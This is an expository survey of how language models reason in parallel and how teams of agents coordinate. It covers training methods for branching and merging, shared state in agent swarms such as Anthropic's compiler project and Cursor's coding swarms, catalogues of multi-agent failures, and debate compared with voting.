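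PaCoRe's largest setting uses 32 copies in the first round, 4 in the second and 1 in the third. On a contest problem, these 37 chains total about 1.8 million tokens. If the chains are of similar length, the longest path is only about 150,000 tokens, because it runs through three chains, one per round. Each copy's context window has to hold only the problem, the short messages and the copy's own reasoning. When the researchers passed on the full reasoning instead, accuracy fell as the amount of text grew. Copies within a round exchange nothing, but each round depends on the one before, so PaCoRe lies between independent copies and a team.

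Hu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning to reason alone. They stored 24 of its conclusions for each training problem, then showed the model 16 to 24 of them at a time and rewarded it for a correct result. They left out mathematics problems on which nine or more of the 24 conclusions were right, so that voting would rarely be enough. For programming problems, the cut-off was 15. The table shows the results on HMMT 2025.

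| Method | Tokens per problem | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One chain by the original model | 48,000 | 75.4 |
| Vote among 16 chains | 773,000 | 85.9 |
| Vote among 256 chains | 12,376,000 | 84.7 |
| PaCoRe, 4 copies then 1 | 243,000 | 88.1 |
| PaCoRe, 16 copies then 1 | 869,000 | 92.9 |
| PaCoRe, 32 copies, then 4, then 1 | 1,796,000 | 94.5 |

OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 scored 93.2% with 16,000 tokens, so the small model needed more than a hundred times as many tokens to do slightly better. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the largest setting raised the score from 70.6% to 78.2%, still below GPT-5's 83.5%.

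Hu and colleagues also claim that models trained only to reason alone tend to fall back on something like a majority vote when answers are short and easy to compare. On programming problems, such models often ignore the messages and start again, which the researchers call "Reasoning Solipsism". Before the new training, the model's programming score did not improve when it received results from more chains, and its solutions almost never contained words such as "reference". During training, the score began to improve with more chains, and such words appeared more often. The model also became more likely to find a right answer when every message was wrong.

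This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A model that ignored the messages could also find a right answer when they were all wrong, and training may have made it better at solving problems on its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised another model's LiveCodeBench score from 66% to 74%. The effect on programming may therefore come partly from better independent reasoning and partly from better use of the messages.

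PaCoRe rewards only the copy that merges the others' work, while *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) also trains the copies that produce that work. Its method samples a pool of chains, forms several sets from it, and has the model merge each set a few times. A set's score is the share of its merges that reach a right answer, and each chain earns credit according to the average score of the sets that contain it. A chain with a useful idea but a wrong conclusion, which would earn nothing in ordinary training, can therefore earn credit if merges that include it succeed more often. With equal training computation, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way did up to 15% better with parallel chains and merging than one trained by the ordinary method.

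### Checking and revising computer programs

Voting does not suit programming tasks, because correct programs can differ in every line. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead had Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, judge its own programs for 456 hard problems from programming contests. They had first tried using reinforcement learning to lengthen the model's single chains of reasoning, but when these chains averaged 100,000 tokens, one training step took about four hours on 256 chips.

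Their system runs up to 16 threads, which never exchange anything. Each thread goes through up to 16 rounds:

1. The model writes a program, or revises the one from the previous round.
2. It judges the program eight separate times, reasoning about how the program runs and where it might fail.
3. If all eight verdicts are favourable, the thread stops. Otherwise, the software picks an unfavourable verdict at random and passes its reasoning to the next round.

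The system compares the programs from all threads and rounds and returns the one with the most favourable verdicts. If programs tie, it picks the one from the earliest round, because revising a correct program in response to a mistaken criticism can break it. The contest's own tests are used only for the final scoring.

| Arrangement | Tokens per problem | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no checking | 60,000 | 34 |
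| Several threads, one round each | 160,000 | 45 |
| One thread, several rounds | 160,000 | 49 |
| One thread, up to 16 rounds | 500,000 | 55 |
| 16 threads, up to 16 rounds each | 7,600,000 | 61 |

GPT-5 scored about 46% at its high reasoning setting. Sequential revision used tokens more efficiently than parallel attempts at every token budget, because a revision has a specific criticism to work from, which a new thread lacks. But revision levelled off at 55%. Adding threads then raised the score by six points, using about 15 times as many tokens, since another thread could try a different approach. The threads can run at the same time, so waiting time increases much less than token use.

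The final 61% is about what a perfect verifier would achieve by choosing from 16 unrevised programs. If every problem were equally hard, the best-of-N formula would give a perfect verifier more than 99%. Selection remained a weakness. In a test of an early version of the model with eight threads and no revision, one verdict per program gave 43% and eight verdicts per program gave 48%. Perfect selection would have given 54%.

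Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of training. One model learned to judge programs and then to write them, always as separate tasks. The other practised the whole sequence of writing, judging and revising. With one program per problem, the separately trained model scored 38%, four points more than the other. The other model caught up at about two million tokens and finished at 61%, against 60% for the separately trained model. One point is fewer than five of the 456 problems, so the skills learned separately carried over almost completely to the full procedure.

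That is only weak evidence about teamwork, because the threads never had to communicate. The training on the whole sequence also rewarded each step for its own result, so the model earned nothing extra when a verdict helped the next revision. How rewards were compared mattered more than whether training was separate or combined. The successful version compared each reward with the average for the same step. A version that pooled the rewards for writing and judging reached only about 51%, but the researchers tested that version with at most eight threads and eight rounds.

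In PaCoRe's experiments on HMMT 2025, by contrast, running chains side by side and merging them did better than running the same number one after another. The results probably differ because each chain in PaCoRe's sequential version saw only the previous chain's conclusion, while the ByteDance model saw a detailed criticism and had been trained to produce such criticism. This training seems to matter, because when Wunderlich and colleagues had a model without it criticise and revise its own answers, the model did worse than a single chain.

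## Branching inside a single model's reasoning

Independent copies start from the original problem, so they repeat the same opening steps. A model that branches avoids this by reasoning in one thread until it can divide the work, then splitting into parallel threads that later rejoin. In early versions such as Skeleton-of-Thought, a prompt fixed the branching in advance. Since 2025, researchers have trained models to choose when to split, what to give each thread and what to bring back from it.

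### Spawn and join

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, gave a model two commands modelled on the way operating systems run several tasks at once. Their test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to reach a target. With 1, 4, 6 and 8 and a target of 10, for example, (8 − 6) × (4 + 1) is a solution. The procedure has four steps:

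1. The parent thread reasons until it writes a spawn command containing a list of messages. The software starts one child thread for each message.
2. Each child receives only its own message, such as a partial calculation to continue from. It has no access to the parent's earlier reasoning or to the other children.
3. A child ends by writing a join command with the text it wants to return. In Countdown, a successful child returns its solution, and a failed one returns no solution path.
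4. When every child has ended, the parent continues from its own earlier text and the returned messages.

The children's failed attempts therefore never take up space in the parent's context window, but the parent cannot check those attempts or use one that nearly succeeded.

Pan and colleagues trained a very small model from scratch, with 228 million parameters and a context window of 4,096 tokens. They first trained it to imitate 500,000 search records written by a conventional program. They then used reinforcement learning to train the parent and child threads together, rewarding only a correct final answer, with no bonus for branching or speed.

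The trained model solved 83.4% of the puzzles, against 60.0% for a similar model that searched in a single chain with the same window. The branching model could write more in total because each child had its own window. But it also did better in a test before reinforcement learning that held total tokens at about 20,000, solving 80.1% against 66.6% for a vote among seven single chains. Below about 4,000 tokens, it did worse than a single chain because the commands and messages used up part of the budget. With about five seconds per puzzle, branching solved 75.2% and the single chain 57.3%, although the children ran on extra chips.

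Reinforcement learning raised the branching model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4% and the average number of children from 6.1 to 8.2. When Pan and colleagues made the model use ten children, its accuracy was 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after. The model had learned to search more widely, but it was no better at searching with a given number of children.

### Learning to branch on mathematics problems

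Countdown splits neatly, and a program can write any number of examples. Mathematics problems are harder to start on, because an ordinary model almost never branches by itself, so reinforcement learning has no branching to reward. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-R1*, first asked a stronger model to write examples. It produced correctly formatted ones for about 84% of the easy GSM8K problems and for none of a harder set. They therefore taught the format on easy problems and left the hard ones to reinforcement learning. The training of their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had three stages:

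1. The model imitated examples based on the roughly 7,000 GSM8K training problems.
2. In reinforcement learning on the same problems, an attempt earned +1 if it branched at least once and reached the right answer, and −1 otherwise.
3. In reinforcement learning on the harder problems, only the answer counted.

When the trained model branches, several threads continue from the text so far. The model then summarises the threads and continues with both their text and the summary in its context. It averaged 48.9% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 45.1% for a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems alone. On AIME 2025 it scored 19.2%, against 14.8%. The main results give accuracy but not the length of the longest path, so they do not show whether the answers came sooner.

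As reinforcement learning went on, the model branched steadily later in its solutions. Early in training, it branched to look for an approach. Later, it tended to find an answer in a single chain first and then branch to verify it from several angles. Zheng and colleagues suggest that branching early in a solution became harmful once the model could solve more problems without it, since a bad branch could spoil a solution that was heading towards the right answer. Their explanation is plausible but not proven, because it rests on the position of the branches and on sample solutions.

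Rewarding branching directly could reduce accuracy. In a variant where threads could not attend to one another, the model branched in only 13.6% of its solutions when rewarded for accuracy alone. A reward aimed at branching raised that to 80.3%, but accuracy on the AMC, another American contest, fell from 69.7% to 59.4%. Alternating between the two rewards led the model to branch in 63.0% of its solutions, with an accuracy of 67.5%.

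Branching also helped as a temporary stage of training. In one run, Zheng and colleagues encouraged it for the first 200 training steps and then rewarded accuracy alone. The model branched less and less, but its AIME 2025 accuracy rose to a peak of 25.6%, a 43% relative improvement over the single-chain baseline. Practice with parallel threads had apparently improved the model's sequential reasoning, whereas teams of copies would need sequential skill to transfer to parallel work.

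### Training for a short longest path

Mahankali, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Divide-and-Conquer CoT*, made reducing waiting time part of the goal. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model already trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. A "director" reasons for a while, describes three subtasks and starts three workers. Each worker inherits everything the director has written, and the director later reads everything the workers have written. Sharing the full text avoids the loss of detail that can occur with Pan and colleagues' short messages, but it fills the director's context faster. Companies have since used similar training to teach orchestrators to delegate to subagents that use tools.

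For one round of branching, the longest path is

|S₁| + max(|W₁|, |W₂|, |W₃|) + |S₂|

where S₁ and S₂ are the director's text before and after the split, W₁ to W₃ are the workers' texts, and the bars mean length in tokens. If the director writes 2,000 tokens, the workers write 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500, and the director finishes with 500, the longest path is 5,000 tokens out of a total of 7,500.

The model was first trained to imitate 3,411 of its own solutions, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten in the new format. This substantially lowered its accuracy, and about a third of its answers still did not branch. Reinforcement learning in four stages then restored the accuracy. A correct answer earned 1 point in the right format and 0.5 in any other, minus a penalty for long paths. In the first stages, the penalty rose linearly from zero at 2,000 tokens to 0.1 at 7,500.

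Training on easy problems made the model faster but less accurate on harder ones. When every attempt at a problem was right, the attempts differed mainly in length, so the model learned to be brief. Partway through training, the researchers dropped the problems the model always got right. Accuracy then improved again, and the paths grew longer. The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Longest path (tokens) |
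|---|---|---|
| Original single chain | 40.2 | 9,540 |
| Single chain, after training with a heavy length penalty | 39.0 | 6,023 |
| Director and workers | 41.9 | 5,974 |
| Director and workers, after training with a heavy length penalty | 40.9 | 4,740 |

Across six benchmarks, the director and workers shortened the original model's longest path by 35 to 41% and changed accuracy by −1.5 to +1.7 points. The largest loss was on Minerva Math, perhaps because its problems involve calculations that have to be done in order.

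Much of the saving came from writing less rather than from working in parallel. As the second row shows, training a single chain to be brief shortened its path by more than a third, for a loss of about one point. Of the two models with heavy penalties, the one that branched had a path only about 20% shorter. On AIME 2024, the director and workers together wrote about 7,000 tokens, slightly less than 1.2 times the longest path. Roughly two-thirds of the reduction in path length from 9,540 tokens therefore came from writing less, and the rest from writing in parallel.

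### Subtasks and alternatives

A model can branch for two reasons, which *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls subtask and trial parallelism. Subtasks are parts of a solution that are all necessary. For example, a geometry problem may require two distances, and two threads can each calculate one. Trials are alternative attempts, and one success may be enough. To make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10, several threads can test different combinations until one finds 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9.

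To measure how common each kind is, the researchers had a language model label the parallelizable steps in nine models' reasoning. They used the first 100 problems from each of two collections, OpenMathReasoning and the harder Humanity's Last Exam. For six of the models, the table gives the share of these steps that were trials; the rest of the steps were subtasks.

| Model | Trials, OpenMathReasoning (%) | Trials, Humanity's Last Exam (%) |
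|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 57.0 | 57.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.1 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.6 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6 | 76.1 |

All nine models had a higher share of trials on the harder collection, Humanity's Last Exam, where trials were the majority for every model. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because that collection also covers many subjects besides mathematics. For the commercial models, the labels describe published summaries, since the companies hide the full reasoning. Still, the pattern suggests that on hard problems much of the potential for parallel work comes from trying several ideas at once, and less from dividing up a known plan.

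Parason is also a training method, tested on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model learns to mark each branch as a subtask or a trial. Training can give correct answers extra reward for using either kind of branch or for keeping the longest path short. A bonus for trials raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 82.2% to 84.7%, but lengthened the average longest path from 13,200 to 14,500 tokens. With a smaller bonus and a penalty for long paths, the model reached 83.8% accuracy, and its longest path averaged 12,100 tokens.

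The paper's headline speed-up of about 1.7 is the total number of tokens divided by the number on the longest path. A model can raise that ratio by writing more branches, even if it finishes no sooner. In measured time on AIME 2024, parallel execution was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as sequential execution. On the hardest six problems, it took 487 seconds instead of 716. Training helped most when the longest path was kept short. With that path limited to 8,192 tokens, the version with the largest subtask bonus solved 60.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 41.8% before reinforcement learning. With a limit of 24,576 tokens, the scores were 75.7% and 70.2%.

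### Messages between running threads

In all these designs, threads return results only when they finish. The parent has to wait for the slowest thread, and a discovery in one thread cannot help another that is still working. *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) added two commands, send and receive. A thread can send a message to any other thread and keep working, or it can pause until a message arrives from the threads it names. Each thread keeps its own text until it stops, so it can answer a second question without starting again.

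In Sudoku, for example, the system gives every cell its own thread, which works out the values the cell can still take. If only one is left, the thread sends it to the threads for the other cells in the same row, column and box, and then stops. Otherwise it waits for messages from them. In a 9 × 9 grid, each of the 81 threads communicates with only 20 others.

This local communication keeps contexts short. Suppose N threads work for T rounds, and in each round a thread needs messages of M tokens from at most k others. If its own reasoning is proportional to what it reads, the largest context grows as follows:

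- In a single chain, which contains everything, it grows in proportion to T × N × k × M.
- With spawn and join, where every message passes through the parent, it grows in proportion to T × N × M.
- With direct messages, it grows in proportion to T × k × M.

A 25 × 25 grid has 625 cells with 64 neighbours each, so direct messages need roughly a tenth of the context that spawn and join needs, ignoring constant factors. In the experiments, the longest path with direct messages grew as the number of cells to the power of about 1.2, compared with 1.8 for the other two arrangements. Doubling the number of cells therefore made the path about 2.3 times as long, rather than 3.5 times.

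Liu and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for each arrangement. The table shows the share of puzzles solved and the average time. A dash means that the contexts were too long for training or that training required too much computation.

| Grid | Direct messages | Spawn and join | Single chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 100%, 2.1 s | 100%, 2.9 s | 99%, 4.5 s |
| 9 × 9 | 100%, 15 s | 93%, 60 s | – |
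| 16 × 16 | 92%, 118 s | – | – |
| 25 × 25 | 72%, 1,017 s | – | – |

OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, working without tools, solved 4 of 20 puzzles at the largest size. Comparing it with the small model gives little evidence about general ability, because the small model had imitated records of a procedure that specified which threads should exchange messages. All the puzzles could also be solved by repeatedly filling in cells that had only one possible value left.

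Messages also let a team of threads stop early. The researchers tested this on 3-SAT, a problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A thread tries both values of a variable by starting two children. As soon as one child reports a solution, the parent stops the other, whereas under spawn and join it would wait for both. The system with messages was faster at every problem size, and the gain was greatest when one branch took much longer than the other.

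Larger models could follow the protocol without being trained on it. To answer questions about long documents, Liu and colleagues prompted Qwen3-30B-A3B to give each thread one part of the text. The threads sent summaries to a parent, which could then send any of them further questions. This system scored 37.8% in an average of 61 seconds, against 29.7% in 106 seconds for a system whose workers lost their context after reporting. With a newer Qwen model, the two systems scored about the same (46.5% and 46.7%), but the messaging system took less than half the time. On questions about code repositories, however, the messaging system scored 28%, against 52% for the other. Prompting can therefore produce some teamwork when the prompt assigns each thread's role. Open-ended tasks are harder because each thread has to decide which others to contact and when.

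### A shared pool of findings

If nobody knows in advance which branch will need a result, the system can offer it to all of them. *Share More, Search Less* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Collaborative Parallel Thinking, which needs no training. Its branches share partial findings as they go, whereas PaCoRe's copies pass on conclusions only at the end of a round. After every 2,048 tokens, the model extracts short notes from each branch, such as an intermediate result, a constraint or a counterexample. The software discards notes that closely resemble existing ones and adds at most 512 of the rest to every branch's prompt.

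It addresses the waste that comes from branches rediscovering the same things. In a simplified statistical model, Wang and colleagues assume that the errors in any two branches' findings have a correlation of ρ. K branches then provide as much information as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 64 branches are worth about 8.8 independent ones, and no number of branches is worth more than 10. Sharing should help by removing known results from what each branch still has to find.

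Branches that read the same notes too soon may all follow the same idea. The system therefore waits to share them until the rate of new findings drops below 40% of its initial level, and it stops sharing when the rate drops below 10%. In a test with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 64 branches on problems from the 2024 HMMT contest, the average branch was right 58.4% of the time. Sharing from the start lowered this to 53.1%, and waiting until the rate dropped below 30% lowered it to 53.9%.

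With 8 to 128 branches, the method was generally more accurate than independent sampling for a similar waiting time. Extracting and filtering notes took about 67 of the 399 seconds per problem on HMMT 2025 with the 4-billion-parameter model. Changing a prompt also invalidates the stored attention results for the text after it, so the model may have to reprocess a branch's whole history. The branches wrote fewer tokens, but the method compared less well on total arithmetic.

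### Shared attention memory

Threads can avoid this rereading by sharing the attention memory itself. This memory, the KV cache, holds two vectors per token in each attention layer, a key and a value (*DéjàVu*, 2024). To write the next token, the model compares a new query vector with the stored keys, which determines how much weight each value gets. A thread normally attends only to its own history, but in *Group Think* (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025) it also attends to the cache entries of every other thread.

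The threads write in step, one token at a time. If N threads have each written k tokens, token k + 1 of every thread depends on the problem and on all N × k tokens so far. A thread that starts duplicating another's work can therefore change course mid-sentence. The software gives each thread its own range of positions in the text, such as 110 to 169 for one and 170 to 219 for another, and fills the ranges in parallel. This works with existing models without changing their weights. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov et al., 2025) describes a similar system and also tests different ways of arranging the shared memory.

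Shared memory saves work mainly because threads don't have to write, send or reread messages. In Divide-and-Conquer CoT, by contrast, the model processes the workers' text a second time when the director reads it, because it first computed each worker's vectors in isolation. Shared memory also suits a phone or laptop with a single user. The chip has idle capacity because there are no other users' requests to batch, so it can run extra threads with little delay.

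Hsu and colleagues tested ordinary models on listing items, solving problems that divide into parts, and programming. At first, N threads progressed about N times as fast as a single chain, measured in tokens per thread, but the advantage shrank as solutions neared completion. On the programming task, a single chain stayed far from a full solution, while groups of more than four threads often reached one.

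Each new token attends to the text of all the threads, as it would in one chain of the same total length, so the method loses the reduction in attention computation that independent copies provide. The combined text also has to fit in the model's context window. The threads need the same weights, because a different model could not use the stored vectors, and they have to run in step on closely connected hardware.

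The other limit is that these models were trained on texts that grow only at the end, not on several texts growing at once. Both systems rely on prompts to make the threads cooperate. Hsu and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound and propose training on examples of collaborative reasoning.

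## How working copies share state, and how coordination fails

Agents that use tools may work for hours on separate machines, so they cannot easily share attention memory as the threads in Group Think do. Instead, one agent writes a message, a file or a summary, and others use tokens to read it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares such teams with networks of computers, which can also end up with conflicting versions of the same data, lose time to communication, and have to wait for the slowest member.

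### Five forms of shared state

Most teams combine several of the forms in this table.

| Form | What an agent writes | Who reads it | When it goes stale | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | A finding, question or request | The agents it names | When the sender's work moves on | Every recipient has to read it |
| Board or log | A post in a common list | Any agent that looks | When a later post corrects it, often without replacing it | Reading grows with the list |
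| Shared file | The current plan, task list or notes | Any agent that opens it | When another agent edits it | Waiting for access, and lost edits |
| Version control | Changes to code, with a short explanation | Agents that fetch the latest version | With every change that others submit | Merging changes that clash |
| Orchestrator's summary | A digest of the subagents' reports | The orchestrator and the agents it instructs | When a new report comes in | Lost detail, and a queue at the orchestrator |

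As the number of agents grows, direct messaging is the first method to use too many tokens. If each of N agents sends one message to all the others, there are N(N − 1) deliveries, which is 12 for four agents, 240 for sixteen and 999,000 for a thousand. With messages of 200 tokens, each of the sixteen agents reads 3,000 tokens per round. Each of the thousand would have to read 199,800, more than the context window of an Avalon-M1 copy can hold. A shared board reduces the number of posts to N, but agents read less only if they skip most of the posts. If one of the sixteen agents is an orchestrator, it receives 15 reports and sends 15 instructions, so 30 deliveries are enough, but all the shared information has to fit in its context window.

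Stale information is harder to notice than a high token count. Suppose one agent reads a file, a second agent changes it, and the first then writes its own version, erasing the second agent's change. A lock prevents this by letting only one agent use the file at a time, while the others wait. Optimistic concurrency control lets any agent read the file but rejects an edit if the file has changed since the agent read it. The agent then has to read the new version and try again.

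Git, the version control program that most programmers use, works in a similar way. Each agent edits its own copy of the project, merges in any changes that others have submitted in the meantime, and then submits its own. When two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict and somebody has to decide how to combine them. Git doesn't detect incompatible changes to different files, so only a test or a careful reader will find them.

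### Sixteen agents and one compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The copies coordinated almost entirely through Git. They had no orchestrator and could not send each other messages.

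To claim a task, an agent added a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a folder called "current_tasks". If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the later claim, and the second agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, submitted the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. A new session then started with an empty context, so the agents kept notes on the project's state and on failed approaches.

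Having agents claim tasks worked while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile. Then the team moved on to the Linux kernel and got stuck. Compiling the kernel is one giant task, so claims could not give the agents separate work, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

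Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, translate a random selection of most of the kernel's files while the agents' compiler translated the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the agents' share of the files. If it failed, an agent could give GCC more of the files to narrow down the cause. This let different agents find and fix different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

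After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the team had written 100,000 lines of code that could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, although one start-up stage on x86 machines still needed GCC. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported that Chris Lattner, a leading compiler expert, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The project cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Only part of this reading was due to coordination, because a single agent would also have had to reread code and test results.

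The agents followed the claiming procedure well, but they did not work out how to divide the kernel problem. A person did that by redesigning the verifier so that one large task became many small ones. Carlini does not report a single-agent run with the same budget, so the project is not evidence that a team was the better choice.

### Cursor's swarms

Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, had less success with locks. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes a first design in which agents of equal rank used one shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.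 Carlini's agents probably did better because Git enforced their claims and each claim was a separate file, so claiming one task did not hold up the other agents.

Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control, which reduced waiting but not confusion. With nobody in charge, agents made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that agents rarely used a tool for waiting on another agent's work, and more prompting did not teach them to handle locks.

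The next designs separated planning from doing. Planners study the project, define tasks and appoint sub-planners for parts of the project, but write no code. Each worker carries out one task in its own copy of the project and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner a report on what it did, what it found and where it departed from the plan. Information travels up the tree through these reports, so no agent has to read everything. In a tree of 1,000 agents, sending one instruction to each agent below the top and one report back takes 1,998 messages, compared with 999,000 if every agent sends one message to every other agent.

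A swarm of this kind ran for about a week and wrote a web browser with over a million lines of code, though the browser was far from polished. At its peak, the swarm submitted about 1,000 changes an hour. When Cursor required every change to be free of mistakes, a single wrong name could stop the whole swarm, and many agents would rush to fix it and interfere with each other's work, much as Carlini's agents had. To reach the higher rate, Lin accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommended that an agent clean up a copy of the code before each release.

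By August 2026 a newer swarm was submitting up to 1,000 changes a second, using a version control system that Cursor had built for it. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, lists failures that appear at this pace, along with the remedies:

- Two planners, unaware of each other, build the same thing in different ways in different parts of the code. Lin calls this "split-brain design". Planners now have to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and make sure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question.
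- Two planners know about each other but keep undoing each other's changes. Agents now record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision carries a reference that the compiler checks. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the references carry the result to the affected code.
- Two workers change the same file. Workers tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon their own, because merging properly meant stopping to learn what the other was trying to do. A neutral agent now resolves the conflict for both.
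- A few popular files grow until everyone collides in them. A worker can now flag such a file, and the system blocks new changes to it until another agent has split it up.

The neutral agent partly brings back the "integrator" that Cursor had dropped. In the early swarm, the integrator checked all the workers' changes, but hundreds of workers had to queue for it. Lin removed it and wrote in January that workers could handle conflicts themselves. The neutral agent steps in only when there is a conflict, so other changes don't have to wait.

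Cursor compared the old and new swarms by having both write a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Within each pair of runs, both swarms used the same models and had four hours. Depending on the models, the new swarm's versions answered 73 to 85% of a hidden set of test queries correctly, and the old swarm's answered 11 to 77%. The table shows the Grok 4.5 runs, where the difference in coordination was largest. Cursor stopped the old swarm before two hours had passed because it was getting out of control.

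| | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

The old swarm submitted changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, but much of that activity was duplication and repair, and the duplication remained in the finished product. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both swarms eventually passed the whole test, but the old swarm's database engine had 64,305 lines of code, while the new swarm's had 9,908.

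Cursor changed many things at once and describes only one run for each combination, so it is unclear from the results which remedy mattered most. Engineers developed most of the remedies by watching agents fail and rewriting the prompts and software. Lin advises instructing a model only in what it doesn't already know how to do, such as working with other agents.

### A catalogue of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for patterns of failure in seven software frameworks for running teams of agents. They identified 14 kinds of failure by closely reading 150 records of teams at work. Human annotators applied these labels consistently, with an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. According to the paper's final version, a language model then labelled most of the full collection of over 1,600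 records.

In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, the software researcher Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) lists the share of each kind of failure. The multi-agent frameworks failed on 41 to 87% of their tasks.

| Category | Share of failures (%) | Common kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44 | Repeating steps (15.7), not recognising when to stop (12.4), disobeying the task description (11.8) |
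| Misalignment between agents | 32 | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2), drifting off the task (7.4), not asking for clarification (6.8) |
| Checking the work | 24 | Missing or faulty checks (about 17), stopping too early (6.2) |

Agents rarely withheld information (0.85%) or ignored what another agent had told them (1.9%). The most common failures, such as repeating steps, can also happen to an agent working alone. The table is therefore good evidence of which failures occur in teams, but weaker evidence of how many are caused by working in a team.

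The share of records with misalignment between agents is higher than misalignment's share of all failures, because one record can contain several failures. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reports such misalignment in 53.3% of 1,642 records. It also models how the risk grows with the number of handoffs, where one agent briefs another. If handoffs fail independently, the best-of-N formula applies, with failures in place of successes. With a 10% risk at each handoff, ten handoffs give a 65% chance of at least one bad briefing. A team that passes work along a line may need every handoff to succeed, whereas independent copies need only one successful attempt.

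The catalogue is also dated and incomplete. Cemri and colleagues studied models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that 63% were of types missing from the catalogue's 14, though the older catalogue distinguishes more finely between coordination failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification for multi-round discussions. It is based only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often the same faults occur in successful ones.

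### Debate that does no better than a vote

Coordination can also fail even when every agent follows the procedure. In a multi-agent debate, several copies answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over a few rounds. The group's answer is the most common final answer. Debate often does better than a single copy, but part of that gain might come from the vote alone.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by also counting the votes before any debate. They tested five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The table shows average accuracy.

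| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama 3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Each copy reads only some of the others, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| A central agent merges the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting had the highest average for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones when every copy read all the others. For Qwen, the gap comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six sets of questions, voting averaged 73.2% and that debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting led by about 2.5 points even without arithmetic. Debate was usually about as good as voting or slightly worse, and it required the copies to write and read much more.

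Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy treats the others' answers as evidence and simply counts them. Suppose a copy's belief corresponds to three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. It then hears from another copy with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the other copy is right and the belief rises to 4/6, and with probability 0.4 it is wrong and the belief falls to 3/6. The average is

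0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is where it started. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Individual debates can end well or badly, but on average the copies are no more likely to be right after talking than before.

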